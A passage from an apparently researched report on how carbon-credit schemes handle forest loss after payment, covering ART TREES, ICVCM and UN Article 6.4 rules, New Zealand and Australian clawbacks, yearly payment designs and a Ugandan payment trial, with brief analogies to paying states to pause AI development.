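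They also suspect that the baseline was too high, which would explain why emissions in 2018, before the contract existed, were 62 percent below it. If so, part of the $8.8 million paid for savings that never happened. But a high baseline cannot explain the losses in 2020, 2021 and 2022, because a lower one would make them larger. Satellite data from Global Forest Watch, a public monitoring service, show a similar rise. According to CIP, yearly loss of tree cover in Zambézia's natural forests grew from about 42,600 hectares in 2018 to 75,900 in 2023.

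The Centre for Public Integrity puts more weight on how the government handled the money. Rodrigues and Novela visited 85 community organisations in six districts and surveyed 415 people. They describe poor consultation, unclear selection of beneficiaries and irregular use of funds. When the programme formally closed in December 2025, the government still owed communities 129 million meticais, roughly $2 million, from the second round of funding. Rodrigues and Novela's complaint that $5 a tonne was far below the market price is less convincing, because the centre's own 2024 study found that futures for comparable credits had fallen to about $1.

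The World Bank accepted much of the criticism about delays. By the centre's account, the Bank's 2024 review found that the programme's design and its system for sharing income did not effectively prevent large-scale clearing in the nine districts. The review recommended a smaller programme and faster payments to communities. The critics consider the model a failure, while the British review treats the loss as contained. These views differ because the pool can protect the value of credits that donors have bought, but it does not protect the forest in Zambézia.

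When Mozambique reported its loss in November 2023, it had still passed on only about $1.6 million of the roughly $7 million it had received. If the fund had paid into an escrow account, which holds money until both sides have met agreed conditions, much of the remainder could have stayed there until the auditors finished, and nobody would have had to reclaim it from a government. However, the farmers whose clearing the programme was meant to reduce would have waited even longer for their share.

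## How long a government stays responsible under ART TREES and the Paris Agreement

Mozambique's contract with the World Bank covered seven years of results. A forest has to stand for far longer, so someone must monitor it and take responsibility for losses after the contract ends. The UN aviation agency, ICAO (2026), lets airlines use credits from the World Bank's facility only if the programme has arrangements to cover reversals until at least the end of 2037. The facility's solution is to move its programmes to another standard, run by the Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART).

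ART issues credits only to governments, for results across a whole country, state or province. Its rulebook is TREES, The REDD+ Environmental Excellence Standard. According to *TREES 3.0*, an account of the latest revision by the campaign group Rainforest Foundation US, ART has programmes in 27 jurisdictions that together hold a quarter of the world's tropical forest.

### What it costs a government to leave

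A government that joins ART starts with a buffer contribution of 25 percent of its credits. It can reduce this to as little as 5 percent by showing signs of low risk, such as emissions that vary little from year to year. Most governments have sought the minimum. *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard* (Schneider, Lauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Costa Rica, Ghana and Guyana each proposed to contribute 5 percent, and Vietnam 15 percent.

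Each crediting period lasts five years, and the government may renew it as often as it likes or not at all. According to ICVCM's *Observations in Relation to Category Assessment Jurisdictional REDD+* (2026), when a government leaves under TREES 2.0, the 2021 version, ART cancels all the credits the government put in the buffer pool and stops monitoring its forest.

Suppose a government earns 10 million credits in ten years, puts 5 percent of them (500,000) in the buffer pool and sells the other 9.5 million. It then leaves ART, and the next government opens the forest to ranchers, who clear enough to release all 10 million tonnes. ART has cancelled the 500,000 pooled credits, but the 9.5 million sold credits stay valid even though the emissions savings they represent have been lost. If the government had contributed the full 25 percent, ART would have cancelled 2.5 million. In both cases the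 government gives up only credits it could not have sold anyway.

Staying in the programme can cost a government more than leaving. If the buffer pool cannot cover a reversal, the government must make up the deficit, even if that means buying credits elsewhere. Its contribution to the pool can also rise after a reversal, to as much as 30 percent under the draft of TREES 3.0 that ART published in 2025. And because a new baseline may not exceed the previous one, a government whose clearing has risen above that level earns no credits until it brings clearing back down. As at Kariba, those who owe the most therefore have the strongest reason to leave. An AI agreement made up of renewable five-year terms would have the same weakness if a state could resume development after any term and forfeit only a small deposit.

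### Öko-Institut's objections

Schneider and colleagues at Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, submitted their comments to ART's public consultation on the draft. They consider governments' freedom to leave the program a major shortcoming, because large reversals do happen at this scale. They cite Zambézia and Brazil, where deforestation fell considerably and then rose again after political changes. They want governments to keep monitoring for a fixed period, such as 50 or 100 years, or for a period that begins only once deforestation has stopped.

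Schneider and colleagues also object that the draft set no penalty for a government that fails to submit a monitoring report, and no fallback if a government refuses to refill the pool or if ART itself closes. They recommend treating every credited tonne as lost when a government leaves or stops reporting. They also question one of the deductions from the 25 percent, which they say rewards a statement of intent that any country could supply.

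ICVCM took a more favourable view of ordinary TREES credits in 2024, approving them after concluding that the accumulated reserve was large enough in practical scenarios. That conclusion depends heavily on which scenarios count as practical. If 20 governments have equal results and each contributes 5 percent, the pool holds just enough to replace everything one of them has earned, so a single failure as complete as Zambézia's would empty it.

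ART released the final TREES 3.0 in June 2026. Rainforest Foundation US, which took part in the consultation alongside Indigenous and community organisations, reports that it strengthens the rules on consent and extends the public comment period from 30 days to 60. Governments must also set out how they will agree on sharing the income before they distribute or use any of it. The organisation's analysis deals with community rights and does not discuss reversals, so it does not show whether ART accepted any of Öko-Institut's objections to the exit rule.

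### Twenty years for countries with little past clearing

Some countries, such as Guyana, still have most of their forest and have never cleared much of it in any year. A baseline built on past clearing would earn them very few credits. TREES therefore lets them raise the baseline by up to 0.05 percent of the carbon in their trees each year, on the grounds that clearing would soon increase without the payments. For a country whose trees hold 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, that could add almost 10 million credits a year.

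TREES 2.0 also automatically cut these countries' buffer contributions by 10 percentage points because their emissions had been steady. This deduction assumes that emissions will stay steady, whereas the higher baseline assumes that clearing will increase. If clearing is about to increase, past steadiness is weak evidence that the forest will be safe, as ICVCM noted when it reviewed the deduction. Otherwise, countries earn credits under the higher baseline for preventing clearing that would not have happened.

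On 30 April 2026, ICVCM (2026) decided to withhold its quality label from these credits until ART changes the rules. ART must remove the automatic deduction and develop a way to show that each government's contribution matches its risk. Governments must monitor their forests and compensate for material reversals until twenty years after the start of their first crediting period. They must also provide evidence that clearing is likely to increase.

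The twenty years run from the start of the first crediting period, so a credit for the first year is covered for about 19 years and a credit for the eighteenth year for two. The twenty-year duty adds little for governments that sell to airlines, because ICAO's scheme already requires them to stay in ART for four crediting periods. ICVCM normally requires private projects to monitor and compensate for reversals for 40 years.

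The decision also treats countries with intact forests more strictly than those with more past clearing. This is odd, because ordinary TREES credits, which come from the second group, kept their label in 2024 without a twenty-year duty. ICVCM's reasons are that the future risk to intact forests is less certain and that the governments of these countries were contributing less to the pool. It is now considering whether to require all programmes to monitor after crediting ends and to reassess buffer contributions as risks change.

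ICVCM accepted another lenient rule, under which a country with a raised baseline is penalized only once its emissions are 15 percent above their historical average. Below that threshold, it can keep earning the extra credits even as its emissions rise above the average. ICVCM thought a lasting increase of less than 15 percent was unlikely. It also noted that forest emissions fluctuate naturally, so with a threshold of zero, countries would be penalized for ordinary bad years.

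The Environmental Defense Fund, a US group that supports ART's credits, reports in *Integrity Council outlines path forward for CCP eligibility* (2026) that ART had already issued 58.4 million of them. Airlines can still use these credits, so the pressure on ART to change comes mainly from buyers who care about the CCP label.

### The dispute over the Paris Agreement's standard

Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement created a carbon market overseen by a UN committee, the Supervisory Body, which takes advice from a panel of technical experts. The Supervisory Body's standard on reversals applies only to projects, though the text allows it to be extended later to government policies and whole sectors. Nobody else has worked out in as much detail when a duty to monitor a forest may end.

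The panel disagreed early on about how to organise the rules. According to a first draft from UNFCCC, a majority wanted to move procedural duties, such as handling late reports, into separate documents. In September 2025 the panel sent the Supervisory Body a stricter draft, UNFCCC's *Addressing non-permanence and reversals*, which caused a much wider argument.

IETA, a trade association for companies in carbon markets, objected that the draft would have excluded all land-based projects, including forests. Carbon Pulse's commentary *Carbon Market Integrity*, by experts who had written the draft, argued that it only put into practice what countries had already agreed, that a project may receive credits only when measures are in place to deal fully with the risk of reversal. Both claims could be true, since countries may have agreed to a principle that few forests can satisfy. If so, the choice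 is between weakening the principle and leaving most forests out of the market.

In October 2025 the Supervisory Body adopted a softer text. It kept the panel's division between avoidable and unavoidable causes but, according to a later UNFCCC presentation, included a new definition of "negligible risk", the condition under which a project may stop monitoring. IETA welcomed the outcome as more pragmatic.

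Under the new definition, a risk is negligible if the project would lose no more than a certain percentage of all its credited tonnes over 100 years. The UNFCCC standard leaves the percentage to each crediting method, which will set it using guidance from a risk assessment tool that the panel had not yet finished. The choice of percentage matters a great deal, as the formula for constant yearly losses over a century shows.

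| Largest loss allowed over 100 years | Highest yearly loss that passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 20% | 0.22% |

California's credited forests, which have lost roughly half a percent a year, would fail at every threshold in the table, even with some allowance for regrowth. If the threshold percentage is low, the adopted text could keep most forests under monitoring for about as long as critics of the stricter draft feared. If it is high, projects could stop monitoring forests that will probably lose a large part of their carbon.

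### Three ways to stop monitoring a project

At the same meeting, the Supervisory Body agreed UNFCCC's *Elements related to non-permanence and reversals for inclusion in relevant regulatory documents*, which sets out the duties that go with the standard. Developers must keep monitoring after they receive their last credits, for a period that each method will set. This duty can end in three ways.

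- The developer cancels as many credits as the project has ever received for storage that could be lost. It can do this at any time during the monitoring period.
- An insurer or guarantor takes over. The developer must show that the cover is sufficient for a minimum period and that there is a plan for detecting losses, and the insurer then becomes responsible for monitoring and repair.
- The developer proves that the risk is negligible over at least the next 100 years. It may try this only after the minimum monitoring period, and if the Supervisory Body refuses, it must wait three years before trying again.

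The first option makes the forest credit similar to the CDM's temporary credits, except that the seller, not the buyer, pays for the replacement. The replacements can come from any Article 6.4 activity, so a developer could cancel credits from another forest, which might also burn. The insurance option is still incomplete because the Supervisory Body has not yet written the criteria for sufficient cover.

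Under the UN rule, a developer who leaves without using any of these routes must cancel credits equal to everything the project has issued, apart from its buffer contribution, which the registry cancels. In the example of 10 million credits, the rule requires the cancellation of all 10 million, compared with the 500,000 that ART cancels when a government leaves.

If a project's monitoring report is still missing 180 days after a reminder, the UNFCCC treats every credit the project has ever received as an avoidable reversal. The registry cancels that number of credits from the buffer pool, and the developer must replace them. This protects buyers immediately, but if the developer has gone out of business, the other projects in the pool bear the loss.

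The reporting rules are also stricter than California's. A developer must report a fire within 30 days and submit a verified measurement within a year of the fire ending, compared with 30 months in California. The developer must use the upper end of the uncertainty range for the loss, whereas California's 2026 rules tend to understate it.

Like the World Bank's facility, the UN pool covers only some losses. Suppose a forest holds 30 tonnes, its baseline is 20, and a fire leaves 10. The pool replaces the 10 tonnes lost above the baseline, and nobody replaces the other 10. The project can earn no new credits until the forest has grown back to 20.

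As of 2026, the Supervisory Body has not settled the percentage. UNFCCC's draft revision of the standard would extend it to programmes that group many small projects, but leaves the figure open and lists the risk tool as unfinished. *New Rules, Old Questions* (Arias, Kumbar and Yang, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Supervisory Body approved two methods for crediting efficient cookstoves. Stoves that burn less wood leave more carbon in forests, but the company that supplies them does not control those forests. The standard lets methods for such projects replace the usual monitoring with another approach, provided that approach still makes up fully for reversals.

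### Shorter duties for governments than for landowners

Private forest programmes have also been shortening their commitments. The Climate Action Reserve has chosen a 40-year period for monitoring and compensation, hoping that owners can realistically fulfil it and courts can enforce it, according to a legal analysis published by Thomson Reuters (2026). Private owners still generally have longer duties than governments.

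| Who is responsible | How long they must monitor and make up losses |
|---|---|
| Landowners in California's programme | 100 years |
| Private projects with ICVCM's label | At least 40 years |
| Projects under the Climate Action Reserve's new approach | 40 years |
| Article 6.4 projects | A period set by each method, unless the developer ends the duty in one of the permitted ways |
| Governments in ART (TREES 2.0) | As long as they take part |
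| Governments selling ART credits to airlines | At least 20 years of participation |
| Governments with little past clearing, under ICVCM's condition | Until 20 years after their first crediting period began |
| World Bank programmes selling to airlines | At least until the end of 2037 |

Governments take on shorter duties than project developers, although a state will probably still exist in 100 years and a developer probably won't. A programme can take a landowner to court, or record the duty on the land title so that it binds the next owner, but a government can leave by a cabinet decision. The short duties therefore reflect what governments will accept more than how long the carbon needs to stay in the forest.

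### Why the host country carries the final loss

A government also remains exposed to fires through the Paris Agreement, even after it has left ART or the last monitoring report is in. Under the agreement, countries set their own emissions targets and report their yearly emissions. When a country lets a foreign buyer count a forest saving towards the buyer's target, it has to add those tonnes back to its own total so that the two countries don't both count the same saving. If the forest burns later, the emissions go into the accounts of the country where the forest stood.

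Suppose a country would emit 100 million tonnes a year without any forest programme. In the first year it protects forest and saves 10 million tonnes. It puts 2 million credits in a buffer pool and sells the other 8 million abroad. In the second year the protection lapses, and a fire also releases the 10 million tonnes saved in the first year.

| Million tonnes | No programme | Saving kept at home | 8 million credits sold abroad |
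|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in year 1 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Added back for credits sold | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Emissions in year 2 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Total counted against the target | 200 | 200 | 208 |

The pool cancels 10 million credits to cover the fire, 2 million of which were the country's own. The buyers' 8 million credits are then backed by real savings elsewhere. But cancelling credits does not lower the host country's total, which is 8 million tonnes higher than if it had never joined. If the country sold those 8 million credits at $5 each and had to buy replacements at $20 to meet its target, it would earn $40 million and spend $160 million.

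The loss does not depend on who ran the project or whether anyone was at fault. It also has no time limit, because a fire in 2070 will appear in the accounts for 2070 if countries are still keeping them. A country that receives cash for its results but sells no right to count them, as in the middle column, does not run this risk, because it ends up where it would have been without the programme.

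If the host country meets its target, it must cut emissions by another 8 million tonnes, which is enough to make up for what the buyers emitted. The pool's cancellations are then additional compensation. The pool matters most when the host country misses its target or when the target doesn't count the loss. Canada, for example, excludes most wildfire emissions from the total it compares with its target.

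Many host countries may well miss their targets. The Paris Agreement imposes no fines, and a government that expects large forest losses can choose an easier target for the next period. A fire can also come decades after the credits are sold, so that one government spends the income and a later one has to find the emissions cuts. A government that wants to avoid paying for a private owner's losses needs a law that lets it recover credits or money from whoever holds the land.

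## Making landowners repay in New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand and Australia both have laws that let the government take credits back from a landowner after a reversal. A clawback is most likely to work when a court has power over both the owner and the land.

New Zealand's clawback is part of its emissions trading scheme (ETS), which began in 2008. Fuel suppliers, factories and other emitters must give the government one unit for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. Forest owners can earn units as their trees absorb carbon and sell them to those emitters. If the forest later loses that carbon, the owner usually has to give units back, or "surrender" them.

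### When a New Zealand owner owes units

The rules differ for forest established before and after 1990 (Leining, 2026, *A guide to the New Zealand Emissions Trading Scheme*). Owners of newer forest can choose to register it and earn units. If they later convert the land to another use or withdraw it from the scheme, they must surrender the land's whole unit balance, the net number of units the government has issued for it. Owners therefore can't avoid repaying by leaving the scheme, whereas Kariba's developer could leave its registry and keep the money.

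Owners who fell trees for timber and replant are subject to one of two accounting methods. Under the older one, they earn units for all growth and surrender units after each harvest. Property Brokers' *The Emissions Trading Scheme impacts land transactions* puts the amount surrendered at 70 to 80 percent of the carbon in the forest at harvest. The newer method, called averaging, awards units only up to the average amount of carbon the land will hold over repeated harvests. The owner of a pine forest on a 28-year cycle stops earning units when the trees are about 16 years old, and owes nothing at harvest as long as the forest grows back. Averaging avoids most routine clawbacks because the government never awards units for carbon that the owner plans to release.

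Owners can also register a forest as permanent. They then cannot clear-fell it for at least 50 years, and they need a minister's approval to withdraw it during that time.

The rule for older forest is closer to a payment for keeping forest standing, although it mainly covers plantations of introduced species. Owners of this forest earn nothing for growth. They owe units if they clear more than two hectares in a reporting period, unless they replant in time, establish an equivalent forest elsewhere or hold an exemption. In recognition of this duty, the government offered them a one-off allocation of units, which they could apply for until 2011.

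The debt can exceed the value of the timber. Te Uru Rākau – New Zealand Forest Service's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2022) estimates that clearing 36 hectares of mature pine creates a debt of about 25,000 units. At NZ$75 each, those units cost about NZ$1.9 million, while the harvest brings in about NZ$1 million.

### A debt that passes to the buyer

When registered land changes hands, the seller keeps the units it has earned and the buyer takes on the duty to repay them. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries warns buyers that they can be liable even if the previous owner cut down the trees. Suppose a seller has earned and sold 5,000 units. If the buyer turns the forest into pasture, the buyer owes the government 5,000 units, and the seller owes nothing unless the sale contract provides otherwise. (If someone else holds a registered lease or forestry right, that person may carry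 the duty instead.)

Under this arrangement, the government does not have to trace a seller who may have moved abroad or died. The seller can still pay indirectly, because a well-informed buyer will offer less for land that carries a debt. Buyers can check the land title for a notice that the land has been in the scheme. But about 150,000 of the 1.4 million hectares of older forest have no such notice, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2022), so some buyers may learn of the duty only after clearing the land.

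### Storms and fires

Since 2023, owners of registered newer forest have been able to apply to pause their carbon accounting after a storm, a naturally caused fire, a disease outbreak or an accident. The event must have cleared at least one hectare, and the owner must expect the forest to recover. During the pause, the owner owes no units for the lost carbon and earns none for regrowth. After four years, the owner reports how much forest has grown back. The pause ends only once the forest has recovered and the land holds as much carbon as before the event. If the owner clears the new growth, the ministry cancels the pause.

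The rule suits losses that regrowth will repair, but emitters may already have used the units the forest earned, so the atmosphere holds extra carbon dioxide until the trees recover. If land can never grow forest again, for example after a severe landslide, the owner must withdraw it but owes nothing, so nobody surrenders units to make up for the permanent loss.

### Twenty-five years or a hundred in Australia

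Australia's scheme issues credits for several kinds of land project, including avoided deforestation, in which a landholder who has permission to clear native forest earns credits by keeping it. The Clean Energy Regulator, which runs the scheme, requires applicants with land-based projects to choose an obligation period of either 25 or 100 years, and they cannot change it after registration.

The regulator reduces the credits for a 25-year project by 20 percent. It also deducts 5 percent of the credits from projects of either length as a "risk of reversal buffer". A project that saves 10,000 tonnes therefore receives 7,500 credits with the shorter term and 9,500 with the longer one. The Federal Register of Legislation (2025) lists special rates for some plantation, savanna and tidal restoration projects, including a 25 percent deduction for certain plantations with the shorter term.

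Landholders have little reason to choose the longer term, because it brings only 27 percent more credits for four times as many years of obligation. Storing carbon for 100 years is worth almost three times as much as storing it for 25, by Groom and Venmans's riskless estimates. Australia's lighter deduction makes sense only if most of the forest survives after the obligation ends. In the 10,000-tonne example, the 7,500 credits still represent real savings if up to a quarter of the saved carbon is eventually lost. If the landholder clears the whole forest in year 26, none of the credits represent real savings, and the scheme has no claim on the landholder.

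The regulator never issues the credits in the 5 percent reserve, so unlike California, it has no stock of them to cancel after a fire. The rate is the same for the 25-year and 100-year terms, although a forest is exposed to fire for much longer over 100 years. If losses are steady and nothing grows back, 5 percent covers a yearly loss of about 0.2 percent for 25 years, but only about 0.05 percent for 100 years.

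### Taking credits back and restricting the land

In Australia, the duty to repay falls on the project proponent, who may be the landholder or a carbon company working under contract. The proponent must tell the regulator within 60 days of a significant reversal. A natural event counts as significant if it releases carbon from at least 5 percent of the project area. For human actions, the threshold is 5 percent or 50 hectares, whichever is smaller. In a 10,000-hectare project, the threshold is therefore 500 hectares for a natural fire and 50 hectares for clearing.

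The regulator can demand credits back if the proponent caused the loss deliberately, failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, or did too little to limit the damage from a fire or another person's actions. A proponent who took proper care does not have to return credits after a bushfire. The regulator warned in its compliance update for late 2025 that proponents who had not managed the risk should expect to return credits after a natural disturbance.

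The proponent has 90 days to comply and can face financial penalties after that. Credits already issued stay valid, so a company that bought them does not lose them because of someone else's breach. Unlike in New Zealand, a proponent who sells the land remains liable unless the new landholder takes over the project.

If the proponent does not return the credits, or seems unlikely to, the regulator can place a carbon maintenance obligation on the land. The carbon there must then not fall below its level on the day the obligation was declared, and a landholder who lets it fall can face a civil penalty. Suppose a company owes credits for 4,000 tonnes after clearing part of a 10,000-tonne forest, then goes out of business. The obligation can still protect the remaining 6,000 tonnes because it is attached to the land, but it does not recover the 4,000.

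### Deliberate logging in California

In the earlier example of a California wildfire, the buffer pool made up for all 400,000 tonnes lost. If the owner had caused the same loss by logging, they would have had to supply 400,000 replacement credits. At $15 each, those would cost $6 million, which the owner would have to weigh against the income from the timber.

This deterrent depends on the owner having $6 million. The pool also covers bankruptcy, so an owner could log the forest, pay out the profits and become insolvent, and the loss could then fall on the other members.

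### Owners who did not pay

When New Zealand officials designed tougher penalties for scheme participants who failed to surrender units on time, they believed this had happened only four times since 2008. New data then revealed more than 100 cases, most involving forest owners. The Ministry for Primary Industries attributes such failures largely to owners who misunderstood the rules or received poor advice.

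Nine forest owners with relatively small debts missed their deadlines in 2020, and the regulator reduced the penalty in every case. The owners owed 15,000 units each on average, or about 135,000 in total. That is about a third of one percent of the 39 million units that all participants surrendered in a year, so these failures did little damage to the scheme, though they could still be ruinous for the owners.

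Until 2021, the penalty was $30 for each missing unit, and the regulator could waive it. The new penalty is three times the carbon price for each missing unit and cannot be waived, and the owner still owes the units. At a carbon price of $75, an owner who failed to surrender 5,000 units would have 80 working days to pay $375,000 for the units and a $1,125,000 penalty. The average sheep and beef farm in the hills of the central North Island made a profit of about $64,000 in 2020–21, so the bill would equal about 23 years of profit. The ministry warned that owners could lose their homes or farms.

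The government therefore never applied the new penalty in full to small forest owners. It postponed the change in 2020 and again in 2022, and Parliament adjusted the penalties for this group in 2023. The New Zealand Government's *Regulatory Impact Statement Improvements to the administration of the Emissions Trading Scheme* (2026) proposes to remove penalties where the owner was not at fault and to allow three more years for replanting. These are reasonable concessions to people who made honest mistakes, but they also mean that the strictness of a clawback depends on how strict the government is willing to be with its own citizens.

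Companies can try to avoid the debt by letting themselves be removed from the companies register. Bradwood Forest Ltd had arranged for investors to profit from carbon units and tax write-offs. According to nzbloglex's *Carbon Emissions* (2025), notes to the 2016 accounts of the investors' partnership included a warning that units would have to be returned if the land was not replanted within five years of logging. The environment ministry alleges that the land was not replanted in time and that Bradwood owes units. Bradwood was about to be removed from the register, as happens when firms stop filing annual returns, and this would have made the claim hard to enforce.

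In October 2025, the ministry persuaded the High Court to keep Bradwood on the register. The order preserves the ministry's claim, but it does not establish that Bradwood owes the units or can supply them. A creditor also has to notice that a company is being removed from the register and act in time, which may be difficult decades after the payment.

### When the price moves

An owner who sells units and later has to repay them must buy replacements at the price at that time. Suppose an owner sells 5,000 units and can later make $200,000 by turning the forest into pasture.

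| Price at sale | Price at clearing | Income from units | Cost of repaying | Gain from clearing after repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $75 | $125,000 | $375,000 | −$175,000 |
| $50 | $50 | $250,000 | $250,000 | −$50,000 |
| $75 | $25 | $375,000 | $125,000 | +$75,000 |

The owner has already received the income, so the decision to clear depends only on the $200,000 and the cost of repaying. Clearing is profitable whenever a unit costs less than $40. In the bottom row, the owner also keeps $250,000 of the original payment even after clearing the forest.

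In the top row, an owner who intends to repay will leave the forest standing. But if the owner is a company with no other assets, its shareholders can do better by clearing the land, taking out the $200,000 and letting the company fail. A farmer who owns the land personally cannot escape the debt so easily. If the farmer clears by mistake or fails to replant in time, the debt is three times what the units earned.

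The carbon price that New Zealand uses to calculate penalties rose from $25.60 for 2021 to $67.63 for 2023. Owners could previously settle their debts at a fixed price, which was $25 a unit for many years and $35 for emissions in 2020. The government ended that option for emissions from 2021 onwards.

A government can create the opposite problem by letting cheaper units into the scheme. Until mid-2015, participants could surrender any number of eligible foreign units created under the Kyoto Protocol. Leining links the large stockpile of New Zealand units partly to this arbitrage, in which participants surrendered foreign units and kept their own. An owner who can repay with a cheaper unit pays less to clear a forest, even though the forest stores as much carbon as before.

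Owners can protect themselves against a price rise by keeping their units instead of selling them, but they then give up the income meant to reward them. A contract could instead fix the repayment in money. The owner would know the debt in advance, but after a price rise the money might not buy enough replacement units. A minimum repayment would stop clearing from becoming too cheap, but it would not help an owner whose debt had tripled.

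### Why a state is harder to collect from

New Zealand can collect from a forest owner because it controls the courts, the land titles and the companies register. A payer has no such control over a foreign government. States are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts unless they have consented or the dispute is commercial. Even a creditor who wins usually cannot seize property that the state uses for public purposes, such as embassies and warships.

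A state can also change its own law. New Zealand's government softened the penalties for small forest owners, and a government that owed the money itself would have a stronger reason to do so. No outside regulator can place a carbon maintenance obligation on a country's territory, and the government that made a promise may have left office by the time it is broken. The World Bank's forest facility relies on replenishment from a country's later results partly for this reason.

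If a state took money to hold back AI development and then resumed, the payer would face the same obstacles in getting the money back. The deal could also fail if resuming became more valuable. Suppose the state had agreed to return $10 billion if it resumed, and advances elsewhere then raised the value of resuming from $5 billion to $50 billion. The state could repay in full and still gain $40 billion. A payer that cannot sue can still withhold future payments, but only if it has not paid everything at the start.

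## Yearly payments, and what happened to forests when payments stopped

A payer who pays at the end of each year for forest that is still standing can always withhold the next payment. If the owner clears the forest in year six, the payer has paid only for the five years of storage it received, so it has nothing to reclaim. The arrangement needs no court, land title or reserve of credits, but each year's payment must be large enough to compete with the income from clearing.

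### How large the payment has to be

Suppose clearing a hectare brings in a one-off sum V, mostly from timber, and then a farming profit of a each year. The owner discounts future money at a yearly rate r. An endless yearly income of a is worth a/r today, so clearing now is worth V + a/r.

An owner who waits a year receives the payment p at the end of it and can still clear the land then. In today's money, waiting is worth

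(p + V + a/r) / (1 + r)

The owner does at least as well by waiting if this is no smaller than V + a/r. Multiplying both sides by 1 + r and cancelling what they share leaves

p ≥ rV + a

The payment has to cover a year's interest on the money from selling the timber, plus a year's farming profit. If the timber is worth $2,000 a hectare (V), farming earns $100 a hectare each year (a) and the interest rate is 10 percent (r), the yearly payment is $200 + $100 = $300 a hectare.

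| Owner's discount rate | Payment needed if farming earns $100 | Payment needed if farming earns $250 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 | $350 |
| 10% | $300 | $450 |
| 30% | $700 | $850 |

The right-hand column shows the effect of a rise in crop prices. The bottom row describes an owner who urgently needs cash and so finds it hard to wait for later payments. Such owners are common in poor countries, where a family may cut trees to pay a hospital bill.

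The condition includes only one year's payment. Because the owner can clear the land as soon as the payments stop, the owner has to trust the payer only for the current year, not for the next 30. If the owner sees a 20 percent chance that the money will not arrive, the payer must offer $375 to make the expected payment $300.

The payment also depends on how the owner expects V, the value of clearing, to change. If the owner expects falling timber prices to reduce V by $500 by next year, the payment must cover that loss too, for a total of $800. If the owner expects V to rise by $100, a payment of $200 is enough for now, though the payer will need to offer more later.

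A lump sum paid in advance can be worth as much as yearly payments to an owner who never clears the forest, but only the yearly payments give the owner a reason to keep it standing. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $300 a year forever is worth $3,000 today. An owner who receives that $3,000 at the start keeps it even after clearing the land, and clearing brings in another $2,000 + $100/0.10 = $3,000. The owner therefore gains by clearing the forest the day after the money arrives, so an advance payment needs a repayment duty like New Zealand's and someone able to enforce it.

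### A yearly payment to states

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility, which Brazil launched in November 2025, would pay governments up to $4 a year for each hectare of standing tropical forest. Withholding $4 for each cleared hectare would deter little clearing, so the facility would withhold payment on many hectares for each one lost, as Mongabay's *Brazil launches fund tying forest cash to steep deforestation penalties* (2025) explains. The UN Decade on Restoration gives the same penalties in dollars.

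| Loss | Hectares of payment lost per hectare | Deduction per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing, with a national rate below 0.3% a year | 100 | $400 |
| Clearing, with a national rate of 0.3–0.5% | 200 | $800 |
| Degradation by fire | 35 | $140 |

A country is excluded if it clears more than 0.5 percent of its forest a year, averaged over the previous three years, according to Carbon Brief's *Could Brazil's tropical forest forever fund help tackle climate change?* The German research institute SWP gives the same ceiling in *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility and Its Role in International Forest Finance*. The penalties come from the design published around the launch. The facility adopted a charter in the first half of 2026 and now has a board, according to its own announcement (TFFF, 2026). The board may still revise the penalties.

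A country with 10 million hectares of forest would earn $40 million in a year without losses. If people clear 10,000 hectares, or 0.1 percent, the facility deducts $4 million. At 0.3 percent, the deduction is $12 million. Above 0.3 percent, the deduction depends on whether the double penalty applies to all the clearing or only to the part above that threshold, which the published summaries leave unclear. At 0.5 percent, the country would lose all $40 million on the first reading and $28 million on the second.

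The multiplier lets a payer with limited money create a strong incentive. Paying $300 for every hectare in this country would cost $3 billion a year. The facility would pay at most $40 million a year, yet for each extra hectare cleared, the government would lose at least $400 in the first year and the $4 that hectare would have earned in every later year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the present value of the loss is about $440.

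That is still much less than the $3,000 that clearing is worth to the owner in the earlier example. But it could change the policy of a government that receives only a small part of that value, such as 10 percent in taxes. The rancher who clears the land pays none of the penalty unless the government passes it on through fines, permits or payments of its own. Mozambique largely failed to do this in Zambézia.

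The penalty for fire applies whoever started it, which avoids arguments about blame but makes governments bear part of the risk of drought. The exclusion rule gives countries less reason to limit clearing once they are excluded. Suppose a country clears 0.2 percent of its forest in each of two years and 1.2 percent in the third. Its average is then 0.53 percent, and it stays above the limit until the third year drops out of the calculation. Meanwhile, there is no payment to deduct from, so the only penalty for further clearing is a longer wait to get back in.

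### Two years of payment in Uganda

The strongest evidence on yearly payments comes from a randomised trial in western Uganda, where people were clearing private forest quickly. Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017), in *Cash for carbon*, selected 121 villages and held public lotteries to choose 60 of them for a payment programme. Their sample included 1,099 forest owners. From 2011 to 2013, a Ugandan conservation group offered the 564 owners in the chosen villages about $28 a year for each hectare if they enrolled all their natural forest and did not clear it.

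The group sent monitors to make spot checks and paid in cash at the end of each year. Owners who enrolled and then cut their trees lost the payment but faced no other penalty. About 88 percent of those who enrolled still kept to the contract.

Only 32 percent of eligible owners joined. Most of the others had not heard of the programme, did not know what it involved or had trouble enrolling. Some feared it was a trick to take their land, and some preferred to cut their trees. The average owner had about 2 hectares of forest and so could earn $56 a year. Owners had made an average of $44 from timber products in the previous year, but only 29 percent had made anything, so the payment was generous for some and too small for others.

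About a year and a half into the programme, satellite images showed that tree cover had fallen by 4.2 percent in the villages offered payment and by 9.1 percent in the rest. Jayachandran and colleagues found no sign that owners had moved their cutting to nearby land. They also found that owners likely to clear their forest were as willing to join as those likely to keep it. If only the third of owners least likely to clear had joined, the programme would have saved no forest.

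When the trial ended, nobody knew what the owners would do next, so Jayachandran and colleagues calculated the programme's value under three assumptions.

| After the last payment | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|
| Owners immediately clear everything they had saved | $0.80 |
| Owners catch up over four years | $2.40 |
| Owners return to their old rate | $14.80 |

The last figure is much higher because it assumes that all later clearing is also delayed by two years, which spreads the programme's cost over many more tonnes. None of the three assumes that the forest survives. The delay in the third case is worth only $0.74 a tonne, compared with $39 for preventing an emission permanently, but it was worth buying because it cost so little.

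The World Bank's *Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018) reports a follow-up study by a team that included three of the original researchers. The team used satellite images from December 2016, three years after the payments ended.

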